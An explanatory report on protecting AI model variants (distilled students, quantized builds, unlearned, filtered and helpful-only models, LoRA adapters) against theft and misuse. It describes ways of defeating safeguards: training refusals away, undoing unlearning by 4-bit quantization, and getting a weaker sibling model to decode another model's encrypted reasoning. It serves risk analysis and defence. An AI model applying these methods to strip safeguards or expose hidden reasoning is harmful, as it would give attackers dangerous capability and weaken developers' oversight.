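Traits as well as skills can pass between models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments, published in 2025, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it wrote unrelated text, such as continuations of a list of three-digit numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on this data, which never mentioned the trait. The student sometimes acquired it anyway, for example naming cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small model from Google's Gemma family.

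The effect matters for safety because a developer who reads the training data, or filters it for bad content, would find nothing to remove. How far it applies to small distilled models is less clear. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the most common kind of adapter. If that is right, a developer who trained all of a student's weights would face less risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check this explanation on the GPT models. Another plausible explanation is that a teacher and student with the same starting weights respond alike to training, so imitating any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher's other habits. A student with 30 billion weights can't start from the weights of a model with 1 trillion, so under this explanation the risk would be greater for full-sized variants.

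Yu and colleagues looked for the same kind of inheritance in more realistic conditions. They wrote matched pairs of questions, one on a topic sensitive in China and one on a similar event elsewhere, such as the famines of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from American companies scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about politics, DeepSeek's model scored 45 points higher on the Chinese topics. Its student scored 1.4 points lower, not a significant change from the original American model. The student had learned financial reasoning from the teacher, and its training data gave it little chance to learn censorship.

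A distilled model learns mainly what its training examples show, so it can lack its teacher's safeguards. Models learn to refuse from examples of refusal, and a set of programming solutions contains few or none. Commercial products also rely on classifiers and account monitoring, which are separate systems that distillation does not transfer. A student may therefore learn its teacher's skill at finding software flaws without learning to refuse requests to exploit them. Developers can use this selectivity deliberately, by distilling a model in a way that leaves out dangerous knowledge.

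Screening out harmful answers would not solve the problem. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless coding and defensive security answers may learn skills that apply equally to attacks, and its own study tested this route. A laboratory that distils its own model can address the problem more easily by giving the student separate safety training. It still has to test the student, because the parent's record of refusing harmful requests is no evidence that the student will refuse them.

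### The campaigns of 2026

In 2026, several American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed campaigns to specific laboratories based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Computer Weekly names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the exchanges, some of which used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. In April, a White House memo alleged that China was distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. OpenAI found 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users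 in a July campaign, and said that people associated with Moonshot were at its core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. China rejected the allegations and promised countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

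Most of the published figures count accounts and requests, and they come from companies that compete with the accused firms. They show that someone went to great trouble to collect the outputs, but not how much ability any finished model gained from them. OpenAI acknowledged that the extraction attempts it saw did not necessarily succeed. Evidence for later claims is weaker. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) repeats reports, based on unnamed sources, that both companies relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their newest models, and notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data to confirm them. The accusers also face a charge of inconsistency because several of them, according to Computer Weekly, are defending lawsuits over training on other people's work without consent.

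### Weaker than the parent, but still dangerous?

A developer has good reasons to guard a student less strictly than its parent. The student usually knows less and reasons less well, and nobody can calculate the parent's weights from the student's. Strict security also costs money and slows engineers down, and developers make small models to serve them cheaply to many people. A thief gains almost nothing by stealing a student that is no better than open-weight models. The self-taught model in the experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this argument, at least for narrow skills, because an outsider could have produced it without a stronger teacher.

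As parents improve, their students can become dangerous too. Suppose a test of cyber skill sets the danger threshold at 60 points. Last year's parent scored 60, so its developer protected it. This year's parent scores 90, and a student that keeps 70% of that score gets 63, which makes it more dangerous than last year's parent. Quantized to 4.5 bits per weight, a student with 30 billion weights takes up about 17 gigabytes and could run on one high-end gaming card. A lone hacker who lacks the hardware to run a stolen 2-terabyte parent could use this student at home.

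The comparison with last year's frontier is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that a given student is dangerous, because the strongest freely available models may also have passed 63 by then. A developer can check by running the same tests on the student and on the best current open-weight models, though the result may change from month to month.

### Testing a student

The parent's capability test results are a much less reliable guide to a student's abilities than to a quantized build's. The student might have lost most of the parent's dangerous skill or kept nearly all of it in one field. A small coding model, for example, could be good at finding software flaws and know little about pathogens, so a developer should test each danger separately. Both OpenAI's study and the work by Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after distillation changed which students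 did best. A developer who tests a student straight after distillation may therefore underestimate how capable a thief could make it. A fairer test would remove refusals and give the student further reinforcement learning on the relevant tasks before measuring it.

A distilled student model reveals less about its parent than a quantized build does, because it contains none of the parent's weights and may have a different architecture. It still reproduces some of the parent's behaviour, and a thief who has the file is not bound by the developer's access limits. The thief can ask the student unlimited questions, read its full reasoning and every probability it calculates, and use these outputs to train another model on better material than any paying customer gets.

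The student is most vulnerable to theft because it is small, works without any other file, and needs little hardware. RAND warned that small but dangerous models could defeat limits on outgoing data, and distillation is one way to produce them. A student should therefore keep its parent's level of protection until its own tests are complete. If it falls clearly short of the danger threshold after the extra training, the developer can reasonably remove it from the protected set, which would be much harder to justify for a 4-bit copy of the same parent.

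### Stored teacher outputs

Before a laboratory can train a student model, it has to save the teacher's outputs, and these files can be sensitive even though they contain no weights. A thief who takes them skips the hardest part of distilling the model from outside, which is collecting outputs through accounts that the developer can close. The files may also contain the exact reasoning traces that the public interface hides. The thief still needs a pretrained model to act as the student and the computing power to train it.

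The files can also be small. A million worked solutions averaging 8,000 tokens come to 8 billion tokens, or about 32 gigabytes of plain text at 4 bytes per token. This is less than 2% of the size of the example parent, and compression would shrink it further. Stored probabilities take up far more room. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, the full set for the same solutions would fill 1.6 petabytes, 800 times the size of the parent model. Saving only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, at about 6 bytes each, takes roughly 1 terabyte.

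Reasoning traces can hold sensitive information that the final answers leave out. In *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, Schneier (2026) quotes research into the encrypted blocks of reasoning that AI companies send to customers' computers. The researchers collected 315,320 blocks from public code repositories, where developers had posted their session logs without knowing what the blocks contained. Once decoded, the blocks yielded 182 credentials, such as passwords, and 367 pieces of personal information. Some traces included hazardous information even though the model had refused the request in its visible answer. A laboratory that checks only final answers when filtering its stored outputs would miss this material.

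This research also shows how one member of a model family can expose another's hidden reasoning. The researchers passed the strongest model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker, less protected model from the same company, which could read it and wrote it out in plain text. They did this without breaking the encryption or jailbreaking the strongest model. The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google until the companies responded. OpenAI has since stopped its older models from reading the reasoning of GPT-6.2, according to OKDIARIO. A small distilled model that can process its parent's hidden reasoning therefore needs safeguards strong enough to protect that reasoning, even if its own abilities are harmless.

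A developer cannot control every copy of a teacher model's outputs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought conversation logs from third-party services whose users had legitimate accounts, which makes the practice very hard to stop. The developer can control its own stored copies, and it can decide how strictly to guard them by training a good open-weight model on the files and measuring how much dangerous capability the model gains. Files that push the model past the threshold for dangerous capability should be protected along with the weights. Other files may still need protection because of the passwords and personal information in them, and the developer should delete them once it no longer needs them for training.

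## Variants with safeguards added, knowledge removed, or safeguards left out

Quantization and distillation make a model cheaper to run, and any dangerous skill lost in the process is a side effect. A developer can also reduce the danger deliberately. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge, and data filtering removes dangerous text before the model trains on it. All three can make a product safer for the public, but a thief can keep training a stolen model. How much they reduce the harm from a theft depends on how much work the thief needs to do to restore the dangerous abilities.

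### Refusal training

Refusal training comes after pretraining and changes how the model answers, but it leaves most of the knowledge from pretraining in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote a finding by Jain and others that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves.

OpenAI tested how easily an attacker could get past this layer before it released gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. A well-funded thief would fit this description.

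The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team then trained one version to use a web browser on biology problems and another to solve hacking challenges.

One biology test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert score of 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would have recorded no ability.

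Even so, the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Training on hacking challenges helped very little. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general, such as managing its time badly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached the "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI released the original model and kept the retrained versions private.

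This outcome is less reassuring for stolen models than for gpt-oss. OpenAI judged the release acceptable because the model lacked the dangerous abilities even without its refusals. A thief who removed the refusals from a parent model that had those abilities would have a dangerous model that refused nothing. The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as small and incomplete.

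Attacks that use much less training also succeed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the research and reports that attackers have consistently undone refusal training and unlearning within dozens of training steps, each of which is one update to the weights. The best new defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, though inventors of new defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

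Extra training can undo a safeguard even when the training data is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. A developer therefore has almost no reason to guard a variant less strictly than its parent because the variant has had refusal training.

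### Unlearning and the 4-bit problem

Unlearning aims deeper, at the knowledge itself. The developer collects a forget set of text the model should lose and a retain set of text it should still handle well, and trains the model to minimise

L = L_forget + b × L_retain

L_forget is high when the model still performs well on the forget set, L_retain is high when it performs badly on the retain set, and b sets the balance between the two. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, so that training makes the model worse at predicting that text.

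Developers make small updates during unlearning because large ones would damage the rest of the model. The learning rate, which scales each update, is typically 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0003 in the ordinary training of large models. The weights of the unlearned model therefore stay very close to those of the original.

Rounding can erase a difference that small. On the 4-bit scale used earlier, the file stores every weight between about 0.286 and 0.400 as 3, so it loses the change if unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.32. The 8-bit file keeps the change because it stores the old value as 48 and the new one as 51.

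Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how quantization affects unlearning in models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They applied six unlearning methods and compared each result at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. At full precision, models treated with the methods that also protect other knowledge kept on average 21% of the material they were meant to forget, compared with 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little, and at 4 bits GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as simple rounding.

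The table gives some of the results for the novels. The first three columns show how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and the last shows how well it answers questions about related material it was supposed to keep.

| Model | Novels, full precision | Novels, 8 bits | Novels, 4 bits | Kept knowledge, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
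| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus further training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 |

Before quantization, the unlearned model in the last row looks like one that has never seen the novels. At 4 bits it scores 75.6, or 89% of the original model's score at the same precision. Unlearning by gradient ascent alone survives quantization, but only because it damaged the model so badly that it lost everything it was supposed to keep.

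Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates, confined to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. This cut the 4-bit score of the method in the last row from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the 4-bit model's score on kept knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5. When they applied the technique to another method, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The technique was also very sensitive to its settings.

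These experiments concern books and news that the models had memorised during fine-tuning, and skill at making weapons may not return as fully. Still, a company could unlearn a dangerous subject, confirm at full precision that it was gone, and then restore it by quantizing the model to 4 bits for serving, with no attacker involved.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a more durable removal method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean standing in for a dangerous ability. They also trained a model on the English text alone to represent perfect removal of Korean.

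Researchers fine-tuned a model that knew English and Korean until its outputs matched those of an English-only model almost exactly. They then trained both models further on Korean, and the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. The bilingual model's weights still held much of its knowledge of Korean, although its outputs no longer showed it. A student model with random starting weights, trained on the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

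Developers of real models have no perfect teacher to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning. They tested three unlearning methods on the language task and on an arithmetic task, where the model was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. They then distilled each unlearned model into a new one of the same size with random starting weights. These students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

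How well the student resisted relearning depended on how well the teacher had unlearned the unwanted skills while keeping the others. On the arithmetic task, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on the skills to remove. The weakest method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

Training a full-sized student from random weights takes a great deal of computing, so the team also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

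w_start = (1 − d) × w + d × c × N

Here w is a weight of the unlearned model, N is random noise, c scales the noise, and d runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weight). Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger d slowed relearning but made the repair take more computing. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining takes, and the team needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

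The results on a more realistic task were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the damaged-copy method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge covered by WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Relearning slowed, but the score on general knowledge fell by 4.88%, and rival methods showed a similar trade-off. The team attributes the weaker results to insufficient distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. This explanation is plausible but untested. Korean was also an unusually easy target, because it is separate from English and made up half the training text, whereas knowledge of pathogens is mixed in with ordinary biology.

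Distillation is therefore a promising way to make small models less dangerous if they are stolen. A developer that already plans to distil a cheaper model can first train the teacher to unlearn a dangerous subject, at little extra cost. The student is then more likely to pass the tests for leaving the protected set. The unlearned teacher and the original parent must stay in the set because their weights still hold the ability.

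### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that was never trained on dangerous material has no knowledge of it for a thief to recover. O'Brien and colleagues built several models with 6.9 billion weights to test how far this holds. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A second version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

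The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated tests did not noticeably drop. The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. Training on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on them.

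The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little cost. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material may be harder to assemble. In the 2026 review, however, Casper and colleagues, who include several researchers from the earlier study, say it is unclear whether the need for data would hold an attacker back much. They note that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

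A thief may not need to retrain the model, because they can put the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave each model the relevant summary with the question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a document is easy to find, the attacker could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is stronger for facts than for skills. A strong model could help someone apply the document, plan the work and diagnose failures, and multiple-choice questions don't measure that kind of help. Casper and colleagues knew of no test that compared a large model trained on a subject with one that lacked that training but could search for information. Until someone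 runs that test, a developer can't assume that a gap in a frontier model's knowledge would stop a determined thief who can look up the missing information.

Filtering has also failed in at least one case. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets in the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but not for another of its models, o4-mini. After Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of both, the two models performed about equally well on biology questions, as they did on general tests. One likely reason is that a model can learn most of what is in a large body of text from half of it. The researchers did not try putting the removed documents back, which they name as a limitation, so the study doesn't show how much a thief would gain by doing so.

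According to the 2026 review, filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but to fail for narrow topics and for habits such as toxic language. It is unclear whether filtering works for offensive hacking, because it overlaps so much with defensive security. Filtering may therefore help least with models whose main danger is cyberattacks.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer can't apply it to a parent model that already exists. A filtered version of the example model would need its own pretraining run, although every build and student made from it would then start with the same gap in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could put sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. A thief who took the weights would also have to steal the database to get that knowledge.

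### Helpful-only versions

Developers leave safeguards out of helpful-only models on purpose. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss for their tests. They also used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate how much an attacker could get from o3 by evading its refusals.

A helpful-only version is about as useful as the safety-trained version to a skilled thief, who can train the refusals away. The difference matters more with less skilled thieves, because training a very large model takes more hardware and expertise than running one. A thief who can only run the stolen file would still face the safety-trained version's refusals. The helpful-only version works without further training, as does the pretrained checkpoint to some extent.

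Helpful-only models can also be misused without being stolen, because an employee or outside tester who can send them questions can get harmful help. The developer therefore has to limit and log use of these models as well as access to their files.

Some test versions need more protection than the parent model. The biology version of gpt-oss improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became better at biology, so the original model's test scores would understate its danger. A developer should classify such a version by its own test results and also protect the specialist data used to train it. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have.

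These files are also easier than most to protect well. No customer uses them, so a laboratory can keep one copy in its most secure environment, run the tests there and delete the file afterward.

### One set of weights, different safeguards

Some of the most effective safeguards are outside the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Classifiers block a narrow range of information relevant to biological weapons while the model is in use, and other systems check for misuse afterwards, when there is more time for analysis.

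Organisations with legitimate uses for sensitive science can apply to Anthropic for exemptions from some classifiers. Anthropic checks their identity, their security and whether they have kept to its rules, and continues to monitor them afterwards. An exempt laboratory and an ordinary user may therefore get different answers from the same weights. In September 2026 Anthropic also offered two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have the same weights but different safeguards.

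The two products use the same weights, so a thief who steals the weights behind the more heavily guarded one also has the model behind the other. The classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers, and a thief who took them too could run the model without them. Casper and colleagues make the same point about open-weight models, whose users can trivially disable any safety tool outside the model.

The restricted and public products both need the security that the model's abilities would call for with every classifier switched off. A developer that sorts its files by product name could easily apply strict security to the restricted product and ordinary security to the public one, which runs on more machines because it has more users. The weights would then be only as safe as the public product's servers.

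## Customer fine-tuned models and adapters

Customers also create variants by fine-tuning a developer's model, for example to write in their house style or sort documents into their own categories. Google Cloud suggests starting with 100 or more labelled examples for tuning. The tuned model combines the developer's weights with what it learned from the customer's data, so its theft can harm both the developer and the customer.

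### How hosted fine-tuning works

Customers of a closed model tune it on the provider's computers, an arrangement called hosted fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes the process. The customer uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the desired answer, to its own storage area in Google's cloud. Google starts machines in a separate project for that customer and loads the examples and the base model onto them. The training software keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains an adapter, which it saves in a storage area for that customer alone. Google deletes the temporary checkpoints within 30 days.

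When the customer sends a request, Google's software sends it with the adapter to the servers that run the base model. Those servers use the adapter only for that request and leave the base unchanged, so customers can share a base without sharing adapters. These details date from July 2023, but Google's current guide to tuning still refers readers to them. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows that the customer receives a model name and an endpoint, which is an address for sending requests.

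Even though the result is small, each tuning job therefore puts the full base model on another group of machines for a while, so access to those machines is important. According to Amazon Web Services' *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models*, security controls stop customers from logging in to the main machine that tunes Nova, Amazon's own family of models.

AWS has also offered a different arrangement on Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several developers. AWS opened Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to tuning in November 2024, and its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) explained that Bedrock makes a separate copy of the base model for each customer. AWS may store tuned models differently today.

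### What the providers promise

All four large providers reserve a tuned model for the customer that made it, but they differ more in what they keep and how deletion works. The comparison below draws on the Google documents, OpenAI's privacy commitments of January 2026, AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, and Microsoft's published data terms for Foundry, its AI model platform. The entry on OpenAI's training files comes from ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms.

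| | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the result stays | OpenAI's servers | A storage area for that customer in Google's cloud | Storage that AWS controls | The customer's area of Microsoft's cloud |
| Encryption keys | OpenAI encrypts stored data | The customer can use its own key | AWS's keys by default, or the customer's | Microsoft's keys always, and the customer's as an option |
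| Training examples | OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them | They stay in the customer's storage | AWS does not keep them after the job | The customer can delete them at any time |
| End of the tuned model | It stops answering when OpenAI retires the base | The customer can delete the adapter at any time | The customer can delete the model | The customer can delete the model at any time |

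Customers can usually use a fine-tuned model but do not receive its weights. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* explicitly rules out downloading tuned models that customers access through its serverless API. Withholding the weights protects the developer, since a customer with a merged model would have the capabilities of the developer's model on its own machines.

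Customers who encrypt a fine-tuned model with their own key have some control over it even though they can't download it. According to AWS, a customer can withdraw Bedrock's permission to use the key at any time, after which Bedrock can't access the model. Encryption protects stored models more than models in use. Google Cloud states that customer keys cover the model files behind an endpoint but not data in memory, and Microsoft promises encryption for tuned models while they are not deployed. A thief who broke into a running server could read the weights there, regardless of who holds the key.

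Deletion is less simple than the terms suggest. Customers have to contact AWS support to clear their Nova files from Amazon-managed storage, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs*. Bedrock also lets customers copy models that they own or that another account has shared with them, which adds to the number of files. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that when OpenAI "shuts down" a model, customers can no longer access it. A company could end access this way without erasing any weights.

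### How LoRA makes a small file

A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To run a layer of the model, the chip multiplies a list of inputs, x, by a matrix, W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W as it is and learning an update that is the product of two thin matrices. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the tuned matrix is

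W_tuned = W + B × A

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d. The person doing the tuning chooses r, which is called the rank.

An example with d = 3 and r = 1 shows how this saves space. Let B be the column (1, 2, 0) and A be the row (3, 0, 1). Their product BA is a table with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). The six numbers in B and A produce all nine in the table, but every row of the table is a multiple of A. An update limited to this structure is usually enough to teach a format or a style.

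In a large model the saving is much greater. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds about 67.1 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 262,144 together, about 0.4% of the full matrix. For a d by d matrix at rank r, the share is 2r/d, so it doubles if the rank doubles or the matrix is half as wide. Google Cloud lets customers choose adapter sizes from 1 to 16 on some Gemini models and from 1 to 8 on others.

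The provider never has to add the update to W, because

W_tuned × x = W × x + B × (A × x)

The chip can calculate W × x with the shared base and then add the customer's correction, which takes 0.4% as many multiplications. Alternatively, the provider can merge the correction into the base once and save the resulting model, which removes a small step from every request.

Some customers need larger changes to a model than LoRA can represent. Google says full fine-tuning can reach higher quality on highly complex tasks, though it costs more to train and serve. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* describes both methods for customers, and AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* introduced a managed service for running fully fine-tuned models. The weight difference between such a model and its base generally takes as much storage as the base,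 so the provider can't reduce it to a small adapter without losing information.

### A thousand customers

If all 1 trillion of the example model's weights are in 8,192 by 8,192 matrices and a customer adapts every matrix at rank 16, the adapter has about 3.9 billion numbers and takes up about 8 gigabytes. Customers often adapt only some of the matrices, which makes the file smaller.

Merging each of 1,000 customers' adapters into its own copy of a 2-terabyte base model would produce 2,000 terabytes of files. Storing one base and 1,000 separate adapters takes about 10 terabytes. The contents of the files matter more than the storage saved. Each merged copy has the parent's abilities, so a provider that merges has 1,000 different files that need as much protection as the parent. A provider that keeps the adapters separate has one such file, plus identical copies on its serving machines.

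Merging on this scale would also make it harder to apply RAND's SL3 rule that several people must approve each new full copy. The approvers would face 1,000 requests, and would probably either stop reading them carefully or hand the decision to software.

A thousand customers is plausible. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee writing as davevoutila (2026) reported in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions of those two OpenAI models. Two terabytes per customer is probably too high, since providers often offer tuning on their smaller models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash models. The ratio between the two storage methods would still be large for a smaller base model, because it depends on the rank and width of the matrices.

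### What an adapter gives a thief

An adapter can't run without its base model, but it reveals part of that model's architecture. Its B matrix has as many rows as the adapted layer has outputs, so the file shows how wide the base model's layers are. If the customer adapted every layer, the number of matrix pairs also shows how many layers there are. A developer that keeps its architecture secret should count this as a small leak.

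The adapter can also reveal information about the customer. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many images someone used to tune an image generator from the adapter alone. The size of the numbers in the LoRA matrices and the way the update's strength was spread over its directions both changed with the amount of training data. The best method was off by 0.36 images on average. The same precision is unlikely for language models, because a customer's text file may have thousands of examples, while tuning an image generator may take only a few pictures. A rival might still learn whether a company's tuning project was large or small.

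An adapter is far more revealing when anyone can download its base model, because a thief can add it to the public weights and have the whole tuned model, including the skill the customer paid to develop. A company that builds its product on an open-weight model should guard the adapter as carefully as a full model, because the adapter is the only secret part.

If a thief has already stolen a closed base model, an adapter adds whatever the customer trained into it. For most customers this is a writing style or a way of sorting complaints, which makes the theft no more dangerous to the public. A pharmaceutical company's adapter, however, might add skill in toxicology. An adapter can also remove the base model's refusals, although the thief could do that with a little training. An adapter should mostly work on a 4-bit build of its base model, which has the same dimensions and nearly the same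 weights, but it would not fit a distilled student with layers of a different width.

The right way to test an adapter's capabilities is to test it together with its base model. If the pair is no more dangerous than the base alone, a developer can keep the adapter outside the protected set and still give it the security that the customer's data requires.

### Rebuilding the base from tuned versions

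Merging does not hide the base model from someone who has several merged copies. Suppose a thief steals three copies, W1, W2 and W3, each made by adding a different customer's LoRA update to the same base W. Subtracting W2 from W1 cancels the base and leaves the first customer's update minus the second's.

Each rank-16 update can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 8,192. The difference between W1 and W2 therefore spans 32 directions, 16 from each customer, but the thief can't tell from it which belong to whom. The difference between W1 and W3 also spans 32. The 16 directions that appear in both differences must belong to the first customer. Once the thief knows them, they can use ordinary algebra to separate the first customer's update from the second's, then subtract it from W1 to recover W.

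This argument assumes exact numbers and updates that don't share directions, and real files satisfy neither condition perfectly. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) presents a method that works despite this. It first averages all the tuned versions to get a rough estimate of the base. For each version, it takes the difference from the estimate and keeps only the part that a low-rank update could explain. It subtracts these estimated updates from the tuned versions, averages again to get a better estimate, and repeats.

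Horwitz and colleagues' method recovered base weights with high precision from a few tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and of a Mistral language model with 7 billion weights. They were concerned about developers who apply safety training as a LoRA update and release the merged model, believing that nobody can recover the original. Earlier attacks had restored a model's original abilities, while this one aimed to recover its original weights.

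The attack requires the weights of several versions of one base model, all fine-tuned with low-rank updates. It fails on fully fine-tuned versions, because their updates lack the low-rank structure that the method uses to separate them from the base. A thief could still average fully fine-tuned copies, but would get only an approximation of the base. Quantizing the copies to 4 bits would also spoil the result, since rounding at that precision can mask small updates, as it did in the unlearning experiments.

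In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen worked out from the weights alone which models were descended from which, and reconstructed family trees that included the Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion models. A thief with unlabelled weight files could use such a method to pick out the ones that share a base model.

For a provider of hosted fine-tuning, this attack adds little to the danger of a theft, because the thief needs several merged copies and any one of them already has nearly all the base model's abilities. The customers have more to lose, because once the thief knows the base, subtracting it from each merged copy gives that customer's update. Merging therefore protects the update no better than storing it as an adapter. The attack matters more to a company that keeps its base private and publishes several specialised models made from it with LoRA,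 since others could use those models to recover the base.

### Customer data in the weights

AWS warns Bedrock customers that tuned models can repeat training data in their answers. A customer that has trained on confidential records by mistake should delete the model, remove the records from the data and train a new model. Deleting the training file alone would not be enough, because the tuned weights may have memorised parts of it.

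Suppose a bank tunes the example model on 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. At 4 bytes per token, the text takes up 40 megabytes, and the 8-gigabyte adapter is about 200 times as large. Training does not copy the text into the adapter, but the adapter's size does not prevent memorisation.

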